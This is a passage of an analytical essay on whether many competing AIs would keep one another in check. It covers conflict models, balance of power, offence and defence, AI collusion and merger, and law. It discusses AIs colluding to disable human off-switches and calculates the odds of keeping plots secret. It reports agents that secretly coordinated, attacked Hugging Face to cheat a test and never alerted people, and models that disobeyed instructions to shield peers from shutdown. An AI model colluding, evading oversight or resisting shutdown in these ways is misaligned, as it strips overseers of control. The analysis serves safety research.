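The small differences between the chances in the middle column lead to very different long-run results. At m = 2 the ratio grows from 1.1 to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.6 and then 21, because each gain lets the stronger side field a larger force in the next round. Below m = 1, the advantage shrinks until the sides are practically equal again. This feedback explains Hirshleifer's first condition for stability, that the returns to fighting must diminish strongly enough.

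His second condition is that each side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. More decisive fighting makes this harder, since both sides shift resources away from production. In a simple version with two equal sides, where each chooses the split that gives it the highest lasting income, both spend a fraction m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting. That fraction rises from a third at m = 0.5 to 82 per cent at m = 0.9, where a side with 100 units of resources has only 18 left for production. If it needs 25 to survive, the arrangement fails even though m is below 1.

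Adding competitors makes the second condition harder to meet. With ten equal sides and m = 0.5, each spends 47 per cent on fighting instead of a third, and each starts with only a tenth of the total. A world with many small AI powers could therefore be wasteful even if nobody won. When anarchy breaks down, it may become a hierarchy or what Hirshleifer called *amorphy*, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as when fish feed in the open sea.

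Hirshleifer himself pointed out that the formula has odd consequences. If neither side is armed, the smallest possible investment in weapons raises one side's chance of winning from a half to certainty, so total disarmament can never last. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, therefore examined another version, in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. This version suits conflicts where the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted, and it allows both peace and surrender. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The keener side spends about 66 on the contest, while the other spends nothing and settles for about 7 per cent of the prize, so the absence of visible fighting does not show that power is balanced.

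The model also treats each side as a single mind. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) instead treats each side as a group whose members each prefer that others do the fighting. The arrangement then stayed stable even when m was above 1, though it became easier to upset as m rose. Human armies and alliances have this free-rider problem, which helps to keep the peace in Hausken's model. A million copies of one AI with the same goal might have much less of it, in which case Hirshleifer's stricter conditions would fit them better.

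### What AI might do to decisiveness

Nobody has measured m for conflicts between AIs, but some technologies would probably raise it, and others would change the contest in ways that a single number doesn't capture. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes one way to derive the formula, which assumes that each side's performance depends partly on its weapons and partly on luck. Under that assumption, a higher m means that luck matters less.

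Automated weapons probably raise m. Soldiers panic, tire, desert and sometimes refuse orders, which gives a weaker side a chance. Machines remove some of this luck, so the side with more factories and chips should win more reliably.

Fast copying shortens the time between rounds. A state that conquers a province may need a generation to turn its inhabitants into loyal soldiers and taxpayers, whereas an AI that captures a data centre could fill it with copies of itself the same day. If m is above 1, a small advantage could then become overwhelming within weeks. But copying also helps the losers, because an AI with hidden backups can survive the loss of most of its machines. This makes the version of the model with hiding places more realistic.

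Cyberattack might even lower m, the exponent that measures how reliably the greater effort wins, since a small group that finds one unknown flaw can sometimes defeat a much larger organisation. A lower m is not reassuring, because it does not measure how much the loser loses. If luck decides the contest and the winner takes everything, several weak actors may think a gamble is worthwhile.

### How often states have balanced

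Standard balance-of-power theory predicts that no state will come to dominate, because the others will see the danger and respond by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. Scholars developed this theory mainly from modern European history, so that history is a poor test of whether it applies elsewhere.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) draws on eight case studies, from the Assyrian empire, beginning in 900 BCE, to East Asia up to 1900. They include ancient India, China, Greece, Rome and the Americas before and after Columbus. The researchers counted a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it, so Rome counted as dominating its region even though the Parthian empire remained independent. Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in their cases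 was domination "over and over again".

The cases do not give a probability that applies to AIs. The researchers chose them for being outside modern Europe, where no state achieved lasting dominance. But the cases do undermine the idea that rivals naturally balance each other. The blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, whose author also wrote a review essay on four books about the subject for *World Politics*, concludes that the stronger forms of the theory cannot survive, although a weak form might.

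Domination can also take a long time. China's Warring States fought for about two and a half centuries before Qin conquered the rest in 221 BCE, so generations of people lived under a real balance of power. If AI made history run a hundred times faster, as in Kokotajlo's comparison, the same process would take about two and a half years.

Balancing often fails because stopping a would-be ruler benefits everyone, while the burden falls on whoever does it. Suppose three AI powers would each lose 20 units of resources if the leader took over, and that stopping it would use up 30. Together they would save 60 by spending 30. But none would spend 30 alone to save its own 20, and each would rather let the other two supply the 30. The leader can also make separate offers to its rivals. In the example with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of computing power, the leader needs only to win over the actor with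 20 to command a majority. That actor may accept because it distrusts the one with 30 more, or because it expects the leader to win anyway.

States have also often been unsure whom to fear. By the time they agreed, the dominant power was sometimes too strong to stop, or an alliance against the old leader had let a new one rise. AIs might identify the threat sooner, because they could exchange information quickly and perhaps inspect each other's code. But an AI skilled at hiding its plans would make the problem worse.

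Distance also affects whether states restrain an aggressor. A state's power declines as its armies travel, so remote states are hard to conquer, but they are also tempted to leave the fighting to the aggressor's neighbours. On a computer network every AI is close to every other, so all of them have reason to worry early about an aggressor, but the aggressor can also reach all of them with little extra effort.

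Newcomers have sometimes preserved a balance of power. Russia and the United States joined the European contest from its edges and helped defeat states that might otherwise have dominated the centre. New AI developers could do something similar if they could get enough chips, but a leader that controlled the chip supply could keep them out.

### Brin's proposal and the cost of attack

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin thinks AIs can be made to hold one another to account. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 Wired article, he argued that AIs should be distinct individuals that compete and have reasons to expose each other's misconduct. He likes to compare this to law, where a person attacked by a clever and aggressive lawyer hires another lawyer instead of trying to become cleverer than the first.

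For this to work, others must be able to tell which AI did what. Brin proposed that each AI keep a registered core of its identity, a "soul kernel", in a particular piece of hardware, even if the rest of it runs in many places. People and other AIs could refuse to do business with an unregistered AI. AIs that reported wrongdoing would earn rewards, such as more computing power.

The rewards address a weakness of balancing. An AI that would not spend 30 to save itself 20 might well spend 30 if exposing the culprit also earned it 15. Registration would help AIs know whom to fear. But somebody has to pay the rewards, judge accusations and detect false registrations, so the proposal works best with institutions close to a legal system. The proposal would also do little good if the informers shared the culprit's flaws or preferred to side with it.

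A more basic objection is that an attack may succeed before exposure can matter. If attacking is much cheaper than defending, one dishonest AI could do irreparable harm while a hundred honest ones looked on. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how to separate this *offence-defence balance* from decisiveness. They multiply the two sides' fighting efforts by different weights, φ for the attacker, say, and 1 − φ for the defender:

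p₁ = φF₁^m / (φF₁^m + (1 − φ)F₂^m).

At φ = 0.5 neither side has an advantage. At φ = 0.8 an attacker that spends as much as the defender wins 80 per cent of the time. To make the odds even, the defender has to spend four times as much as the attacker if m = 1, or twice as much if m = 2. Many AIs could together spend that much, but only if they pooled their efforts or each protected itself separately, because a well-defended AI does not protect others that neglect their own defence.

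A recent test shows how cheap some attacks have become. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

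The institute also reported advantages that a real attacker might not have: nobody was defending the network, a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, and their safeguards were off. The result is therefore good evidence about the cost of attack but little evidence about the offence-defence balance, which also depends on what an equally capable AI could do for the defence. The owner of such a network could spend a similar sum to find the weakness first.

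The main reply to the objection is that well-behaved AIs can find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, if they are at least as capable as the dangerous ones and start earlier. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that such work could build on seL4, the small central part of an operating system. seL4 gives each component access only to what its task requires, so that breaking into one part does not open the rest. Mathematical proofs support this separation, and vehicles and other autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. The essay also recommends that America's National Security Agency tell companies about the flaws it has found or bought, so that they have time to fix them.

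Defenders have to be thorough, because an attacker may need only one opening. If a system has 50 serious flaws and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 50 is only about 8 per cent. If their chance of finding each flaw is 99.9 per cent, their chance of finding them all is 95 per cent. AI could make such thoroughness practical, and proofs can rule out whole classes of flaws. Somebody would still need to install the repairs on old machines in hospitals and power stations.

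The reply is fairly strong for software but much weaker for Bostrom's engineered microbe, because nobody can quickly install a repair in eight billion human bodies. It also works only if the AIs preparing the defences are trustworthy. An AI that repairs every power station in a country could easily leave itself a way back in. So even with many AIs, at least some of them need to be safe, and the safe ones need a head start.

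### Striking before being overtaken

*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) recounts the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that conditions that make attack easier and more effective tend to make wars more likely. If striking first gives a large advantage, each side may attack just because it fears that the other is about to. An actor may also attack a peaceful rival because it expects that rival to become stronger.

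Suppose control of some resource is worth 100, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war today. A expects its rival, B, to improve quickly, so that next year A's chance will be 30 per cent. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. If A waits, B will be able to get 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting next year, so B will then leave A no more than 40. B would promise A 50 today to avoid a war, but once B is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. A therefore attacks, although the war wastes 20 in total and both would have preferred a promise that B would keep.

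In this example, no peaceful division can satisfy both sides if A's chance of winning will fall by more points than the two sides would together lose by fighting. Here it falls by 30, and their combined losses are 20. If each side lost 20 by fighting, war now would be worth 40 to A, and B could let A keep up to 50 next year, so a peaceful division would be possible. Destructive wars are therefore easier to avoid by bargaining than wars that do little damage, and a quick cyberattack that leaves the machines intact would do very little.

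Decisiveness increases the danger. If A is 10 per cent stronger than B now, and B will soon be 10 per cent stronger than A, then at m = 1 A's chance of winning will fall from about 52 to 48 per cent, a drop few would fight to prevent. At m = 10 it will fall from about 72 to 28 per cent. In a rapid takeoff, relative strength might shift much more than this within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate.

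Patience does not necessarily help, although it supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a war can settle who is stronger for a long time, while a truce has to be renewed and each side has to keep paying for weapons. Suppose two equal sides would each get 30 a year under an armed truce. A war would leave both with nothing this year, but from next year the winner would get 100 a year with no need to arm. Each side's chance of winning is one half, so it expects 50 a year after the war. With δ again standing for the weight on the next year, fighting is better when

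50δ/(1 − δ) > 30/(1 − δ), or δ > 0.6.

Raising δ from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the value of the truce from 50 to 150 and the value of war from about 33 to 200. An AI that expects to run for thousands of years might put great weight on the future, and a chance of permanent victory would then tempt it more than it would tempt a politician who faces an election soon.

Hidden backups, spare power supplies and data centres in several countries reduce the temptation to attack, because an attacker can't be sure of preventing retaliation. Nuclear-armed states put missiles on submarines for the same reason. But the threat of retaliation may deter the rising side less as it grows stronger, so that side may also have to give its rival something now that it can't easily take back, such as chips that the rival physically controls.

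Mistaken beliefs alone can start a war. Outsiders cannot check how large a company's lead is, so a government has to guess whether a foreign company is about to pull ahead. If it guesses wrongly, it may bomb a data centre or cut off a region's electricity to stop a takeover that nobody had planned.

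## Collusion and merger: when AIs act together instead

Rivals who could trust each other's promises would seldom need to fight. AIs might become much better than people at making promises that others can trust, but this would not necessarily make people safer. Two AIs that can reliably agree to leave each other alone can also agree to take power from people and divide it between themselves, much as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland.

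The case for many AIs therefore holds only if several strong AIs have different goals and keep opposing one another even when they would gain more by cooperating.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, argued in a 2022 online exchange with Drexler that AIs might collude. Suppose someone builds 20 AIs, each far cleverer than any person, and sets up their rewards so that each seems to do best by exposing the others. If all 20 would be better off cooperating than betraying each other, Yudkowsky thinks it is arrogant to expect betrayal. The AIs do not want the outcome the designer wants, and they may think of a strategy the designer missed. For example, each AI could simulate the kinds of AI it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate is high enough.

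Yudkowsky argued that people could not break up the group by offering one member a better deal, because they cannot join this kind of bargain. Each AI cooperates because it has worked out that the others will do the same if it does. People cannot model the AIs' thinking well enough to make their own cooperation depend on it. If they could, they would not need 20 AIs to watch each other, because they could bargain with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

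This argument works even if the AIs dislike each other and want different things. Yudkowsky made an exception for two AIs with exactly opposite goals, but he thought building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods give.

Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what use those AIs would be if someone else built stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that AIs confined to limited tasks could still be superb at engineering, planning and testing defences with simulated attacks, and that people could use them to secure the world before the stronger AIs arrived. Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about minds, with an alarm in case it started to. Using AIs as auditors has a real disadvantage here, because an AI that looks for deception in other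 AIs has to be good at thinking about deception. But a developer who gives up auditors also has fewer ways to notice that the single AI has gone wrong.

### Whether AIs with different goals are natural enemies

Another participant in the exchange doubted that AIs with different long-term goals would stay allies. If two AIs want to rebuild the galaxy in different ways, they are in a *zero-sum* contest, where one's gain is the other's loss. Any alliance between them would end as soon as one was strong enough to do without it.

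A third participant replied, with Yudkowsky's approval, that this left out an outcome both AIs want to avoid. Let each AI's payoff be 1 if it gets everything and 0 if it doesn't.

| Outcome | AI 1 | AI 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 gets everything** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **AI 2 gets everything** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **People switch both off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AIs' combined payoff differs between rows, so the contest isn't zero-sum, even with a shifted scale, and they can gain by acting together. If they disable the off switch and then toss a coin for the galaxy, each can expect 0.5 instead of 0. They would be indifferent between the coin toss and being switched off only if each hated the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Winning would then be worth 1 and losing −1, so the coin toss would be worth 0. Few pairs of goals are so opposed. For example, an AI that wants to fill the galaxy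 with telescopes would object to another AI's gardens only because they take up space.

The first participant answered that people would have little chance of switching off AIs much cleverer than they are. People would just be a third player, and one of the AIs might as easily ally with them as with the other AI. By this point the two sides disagreed more about whether people would make useful allies than about zero-sum games. While people can still switch AIs off, the AIs have a common interest in ending that power, but people also have something to offer an AI that helps them. If people lose that power, the AIs have less reason to unite against them, but people also have much less to bargain with.

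### Drexler's conditions

Drexler claimed that people could arrange some sets of AIs so that collusion would fail, which is enough to refute the claim that collusion is inevitable. He did not claim that AIs would never collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out six pairs of conditions, with one condition in each pair favouring collusion and the other hindering it, and describes designs that would produce the conditions that hinder it.

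| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design that hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of AIs** | Few | Many | Several AIs propose competing answers |
| **Effect of one defector** | The plot survives | The plot fails | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| **Diversity** | Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have conflicting tasks |
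| **Communication** | Any pair can talk freely | Few, narrow channels | Each AI is linked only to those its task requires |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Fixed models carry nothing from one problem to the next |
| **Common knowledge** | All know the situation, and know that the others know | Important facts are not shared | Training covers only what each task requires |

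Common knowledge matters because a plotter takes a risk by moving first. Even if two AIs both want to deceive their auditor, each may hold back if it cannot tell whether the other has noticed the opportunity.

Designers can meet most of these conditions in the office-like arrangement Drexler has in mind. They have much less control over agents that customers release onto the internet to trade and negotiate. These agents need memory and free communication to be useful. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for a laboratory that wants reliable answers from AIs it distrusts than for a society of AIs.

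Copies of one model pose a problem even in a laboratory. A critic in the exchange thought it quite likely that copies would collude, and knew of no way to make an AI treat its copy as a stranger. The critic also thought that proving a safe arrangement is possible gives limited help to people who must choose the approach most likely to work. Drexler agreed that designers should often treat several copies as one source of information. Designers could also deny the copies a shared clock, which makes joint action hard to time, or repeatedly restart an AI from a saved state under different circumstances to see when its answers change.

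Even AIs that cannot communicate might guess that others like them exist and independently settle on the same plan. Drexler replied that an AI clever enough to do this would also guess that it faced AIs unlike itself, including competitors and judges, and would see that the plan was risky. This reply is convincing only if the judges are different from the AIs they judge. Models from competing companies often give similar answers, so designers cannot assume that the judges are different.

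### Keeping a plot secret

Suppose 20 AIs plot together and any one of them can ruin the plot by telling people about it. If each independently does so with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that the plot stays secret is

0.95^20 = 0.36.

If all 20 always decide alike, the chance of secrecy is 95 per cent. If the 20 are instead five copies each of four models, and copies decide alike but different models decide independently, the chance is 0.95^4, or 81 per cent. Adding more copies of the same four models would not lower that chance, whereas adding 80 independent AIs to 20 independent ones would lower it from 36 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

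An informer also has to be believed. If people dismiss half of all warnings, each of the 20 independent AIs has only a 2.5 per cent chance of ruining the plot, and the chance that the plot survives rises from 36 to 60 per cent.

The 5 per cent chance that an AI informs need not be a fixed trait, because the decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose success is worth 100 to each plotter and failure is worth 0. If an AI keeps quiet, the plot succeeds only if the other 19 do too, which has a probability of 0.95^19, or 38 per cent. Silence is therefore worth 38, and any reward above that is enough to make the AI inform. If it thinks each of the others has only a 0.1 per cent chance of talking, silence is worth 98. Distrust can therefore make an AI more likely to inform, which gives the others more reason to distrust it, and trust can reinforce itself in the same way. An AI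 that knows the others will decide exactly as it does can count on their silence if it keeps quiet, so people would have to offer it more than 100 to inform.

People can discourage collusion by rewarding informers generously and making the AIs unsure of one another. But people have to keep their promises, because an AI that expects them to switch it off after it confesses has little reason to confess.

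### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

A case of mass collusion occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found only three to six instances of an agent considering whether to alert people, and no agent did so.

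Two of Drexler's conditions made collusion harder, because there were many agents and a single warning to OpenAI might have stopped them. The other conditions mostly made it easier. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same unreleased research model, they could read one another's messages, and they worked together for days. Many also had the same problem, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the permitted method. OpenAI's plan to keep the agents apart would have met Drexler's condition on communication, but it failed.

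If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 5 per cent. So either the agents were extremely unlikely to report anything, or they tended to decide alike. The few that considered reporting generally thought it was not their task or saw no easy way to reach a person, and did not look for one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) noted that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed. A clear reporting channel, and training to use it, might therefore have led some of them to report.

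The agents' motives were mostly practical. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program they believed would score their work, and 21 wanted to help other agents or return favours. An agent could have several motives. Still, some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task in order to get information for the others. The investigators saw little sign of the free-riding that weakens human alliances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which may explain their readiness to help.

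This is strong evidence that AIs can organise in large numbers without permission, but weaker evidence that AIs with different goals would unite, since nearly all the agents shared one model and had the same goal. The agents were also not trying to take power.

The investigation itself had a related weakness. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them. With more time, they could have asked a model from another company to check its work.

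### Whether models are loyal to other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that leading AI models sometimes try to protect another model from being shut down, even when this means disobeying their instructions. At first sight, this resembles an early form of the solidarity that would unite AIs against people.

A later study, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, makes that explanation less likely. It confirmed the effect in five models, then compared how four models treated an AI that might be shut down and a human employee who might be fired. It found no significant difference, whereas a model loyal to AIs as a group should protect the AI more. The models may instead have been generally reluctant to harm a colleague, perhaps because of what they learned from human writing, but neither study establishes the cause.

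Some models may favour others in their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how considerately five models treated other models. Two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more considerate towards models of their own family. The researchers observed behaviour that looked like concern for another model's welfare, but could not easily tell whether such concern had caused it.

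An AI may also protect another without sharing its aims, just as a person may lie to save a friend's job without wanting to help the friend rob a bank. But if an AI auditor hides another AI's failures out of kindness, the people who rely on its reports are no better informed than if the two had conspired. A developer can reduce this risk by not telling the auditor whose work it is judging or what will happen if the work fails.

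### Merging into one AI

Colluders that keep their separate goals can still betray each other later. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that AIs might avoid this problem by merging. His *trade or merge?* (2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees pursue their own interests and need supervision.

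AIs might get the benefits of a merger without the need for permanent supervision. Two AIs would build a third whose goal was an agreed mix of theirs and give it all their information and property. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. If the original AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the new one would maximise

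wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects their bargaining strength. Each AI would have to check the new one only once, while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Dai later gave an example of why an ordinary agreement might not be enough. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of conquering B, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over unless it came up ten. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from going to war anyway. Agreeing to the roll would raise B's chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent, so B should refuse. Merging would avoid this problem, because there would no longer be a separate A to start a war.

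The mix of goals can matter as much as the merger itself. Suppose U₁ includes some concern for people, its weight w is 0.3, and both utility functions rise in direct proportion to the resources devoted to them. Each unit of resources then adds 0.3 to the total if spent on the first goal and 0.7 if spent on the second, so the merged AI spends everything on the second. If both functions rise only with the square root of the resources, the first goal receives about 16 per cent. An AI that foresaw its goal getting nothing would presumably insist on a guaranteed share or refuse to merge. AIs with different faults might also compromise in a way that suits people. If two AIs both want to keep people alive, but one wants to remove their pleasures and the other wants to intensify them, they might agree to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone.

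To merge, two AIs would have to know their own goals well enough to combine them, and agree on the weighting w. They would also have to be sure that the new AI would pursue the agreed mix and that neither had kept anything back. This last condition would be hard to meet, because an AI with hidden backups against a surprise attack could hand over its known machines and leave a copy of itself elsewhere.

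AIs that cannot build a joint successor might each modify themselves to adopt the combined goal. Dai thought they could do this if a trusted third party verified the changes. Small groups might then combine into larger ones until only two remained, with no third party left to verify a final merger. That would leave far fewer powers than advocates of a world of many AIs want.

Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, also concluded that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on sharing the protection of those laws. Dai further concluded that safety measures might put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals could not easily merge with one that does not, because the merger would give people a power over the second AI that it had never accepted. If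 merging makes AIs much stronger, those that remained under human control would fall behind. People who still controlled most of the world's chips could refuse to supply merged AIs, but only if they could tell which AIs had merged.

### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might also trust each other without merging. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, two ordinary players both defect and get 1 each. But if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing, a program could cooperate if the other is identical to itself and otherwise defect. Two copies of this program would get 3 each, and neither player could gain by substituting a program that defects, because the other player's program would then defect too. However, a single changed character would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating.

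*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) described a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it can act.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes S true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them in different ways.

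FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when it could have had 5 by defecting. The researchers, who included Yudkowsky, therefore designed PrudentBot. Roughly, it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but exploits programs that always cooperate. People who cannot read an AI's code well enough to set conditions might be exploited in the same way.

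These programs cooperate without memory or the prospect of a second meeting, so limiting AIs to single decisions, as Drexler suggests, would not stop them from cooperating. A designer would also have to prevent them from reading or predicting one another. The result applies less directly to present-day AIs, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers and nobody knows how to use those numbers to prove what an AI will do. An AI would also need some assurance that the code it read was the code actually running.

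### How quickly AIs might learn to coordinate

The main replies to Dai and Yudkowsky are based on these difficulties. A neural network has no separate component labelled with its goals that another AI could copy and average. Critics of the merger argument have compared AIs that inspect each other's weights to people trying to build trust by exchanging brain scans. Running a copy of another AI to see how it behaves does not fully solve the problem either, since an AI that suspects a test may behave well until the test is over.

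Dai answered that AIs could merge without writing their goals down as a formula. They might isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals, or negotiate over the training of a joint successor. He also thought that AIs with clearly separable goals might outcompete the rest because they could combine more easily. If so, competition would favour AIs with simple goals over AIs with goals as complicated as human values. This is a plausible worry about the distant future, but at present developers choose which AIs to build, and they don't choose them for their ability to merge.

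AIs may also find promises harder to enforce than people do. A person who breaks a contract has one body, which the police can usually find, whereas an AI could leave behind a well-behaved copy and break its promise through another copy elsewhere. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem, because any of them could post a message under another's name, and one did so by accident. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature proves only who sent a message, and the sender may still be lying.

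The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than people do, but he expects this ability to grow gradually. Power would then concentrate gradually too, and people could notice the harm and respond before it became extreme. He thinks people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so people will not face perfectly coordinated AIs while they are still in charge. This is a good objection to the assumption that intelligent AIs will act as one from the start, but it is less reassuring about what happens to people after the handover.

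Gradual improvement can also have abrupt effects. In the example of the 20 plotters, cutting each AI's chance of talking from 5 to 1 per cent raises the chance that the plot stays secret from 36 to 82 per cent. If it did stay secret, people would not get the warning Barnett expects.

OpenAI got a warning in 2026. Its agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and in early July their activity caused a system failure that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Three days later, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

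## Law: whether AIs would keep rules that also protect people

AIs that cooperate well enough to plan an attack will still have disputes with each other over chips, electricity and unpaid bills. People settle such disputes through law, and the economist Robin Hanson expects capable AIs to do the same. If the same law covered people, it could protect them even if they were weaker than the AIs and had different goals.

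### Hanson's argument

In 2009 Hanson asked a class of law and economics students what kind of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones with low status and no values of their own. Experts at a workshop around the same time were more willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point. Someone who had to move to another country, he argued, would care much more about cheap goods, demand for their skills and a low risk of robbery or murder than about how people there answered surveys about values, and would not look for a country with stupid or sickly inhabitants.

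Hanson extended the comparison to a time when robots are far more capable than people. Humanity would then be like a pensioner choosing where to retire, with savings but few skills to sell. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai's essay, quotes this part of the argument before attacking it. The argument has four premises:

1. People can live well among strangers whose values they do not share, as many retired people do abroad.
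2. Their main protection there is law, which stops others from taking their savings.
3. AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
4. If AIs use the same law in their dealings with people, it will protect people's property too.

Hanson expected the robots' economy to be so rich that people's savings would buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in it.

The comparison with retiring abroad makes people look safer than they would be. A retired couple who dislike their new country can go home, and their own government may protest if officials there rob them. Almost all their neighbours, whatever their politics, think it wrong to kill someone for their home. People in a world run by AIs would have nowhere else to go, and the AIs might not share even that belief.

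Hanson's approach has a practical advantage, because outsiders can check conduct more easily than values. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but can almost never find out whether it weighs their comfort against its profits as most people would wish. If an AI were much cleverer than its users, everyone except its developer would have to take its values on trust, and perhaps the developer would too.

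### Why the strong might protect the weak

The four premises do not explain why AIs that could easily overpower people would let the law cover them. Katja Grace at first doubted that they would, then found a reason they might. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else until a stronger one forms. The fighting is destructive, and the winners may later become victims. In Grace's account, law is a commitment by those who hold most of a society's power to side with whoever is attacked. A thief stronger than the victim still loses, because nearly everyone else joins the victim's side.

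Members of this majority could abandon the commitment together, but plotting to do so is dangerous. The plotters have to win over AIs that hold most of the society's power before anyone who will act against them finds out. Every AI they approach has a reason to report them, since the majority may also punish those who kept quiet. Suppose 1,001 AIs have equal power, so a plotter needs 500 allies. If each AI it approaches has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of the 500 does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

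A successful robbery also sets a precedent. Once a majority has robbed one group, everyone expects the next majority to form more easily, and members of the first may be its victims. Suppose ten equal AIs own 950 units of wealth between them and people own 50. If the AIs take everything from people and share it equally, each AI's wealth rises from 95 to 100. Let q be the amount by which the precedent raises an AI's own chance of later losing everything. The robbery pays only if

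100(1 − q) > 95, or q < 5 per cent.

In this model, the limit on q always equals people's share of total wealth. If people owned a thousandth of it, robbing them would not pay once it added more than 0.1 per cent to that risk. Becoming relatively poor might therefore make people safer. But the calculation leaves out what an AI could gain from later robberies. An AI that is sure it will always be on the winning side has little to fear from the precedent. It would still need a majority to join it, though, and some of those AIs would have reason to be less sure.

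Neither of these deterrents requires AIs to care about people. Grace also looked for supports that AIs might lack, most obviously compassion. Nobody organises a mass robbery of left-handed people, but this is poor evidence for the power of law because few people would want to take part. Groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead, are a better test. Grace thought law usually left these groups much better off than they would be without it, but had not looked closely at the evidence. Grace also noted that a majority can often rob a minority under the guise of justice.

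Conformity is harder to judge. It keeps people loyal to the existing order, but once enough of them have changed sides, it makes the rest follow faster. AIs from different developers often give similar answers, so many of them might change sides at nearly the same time.

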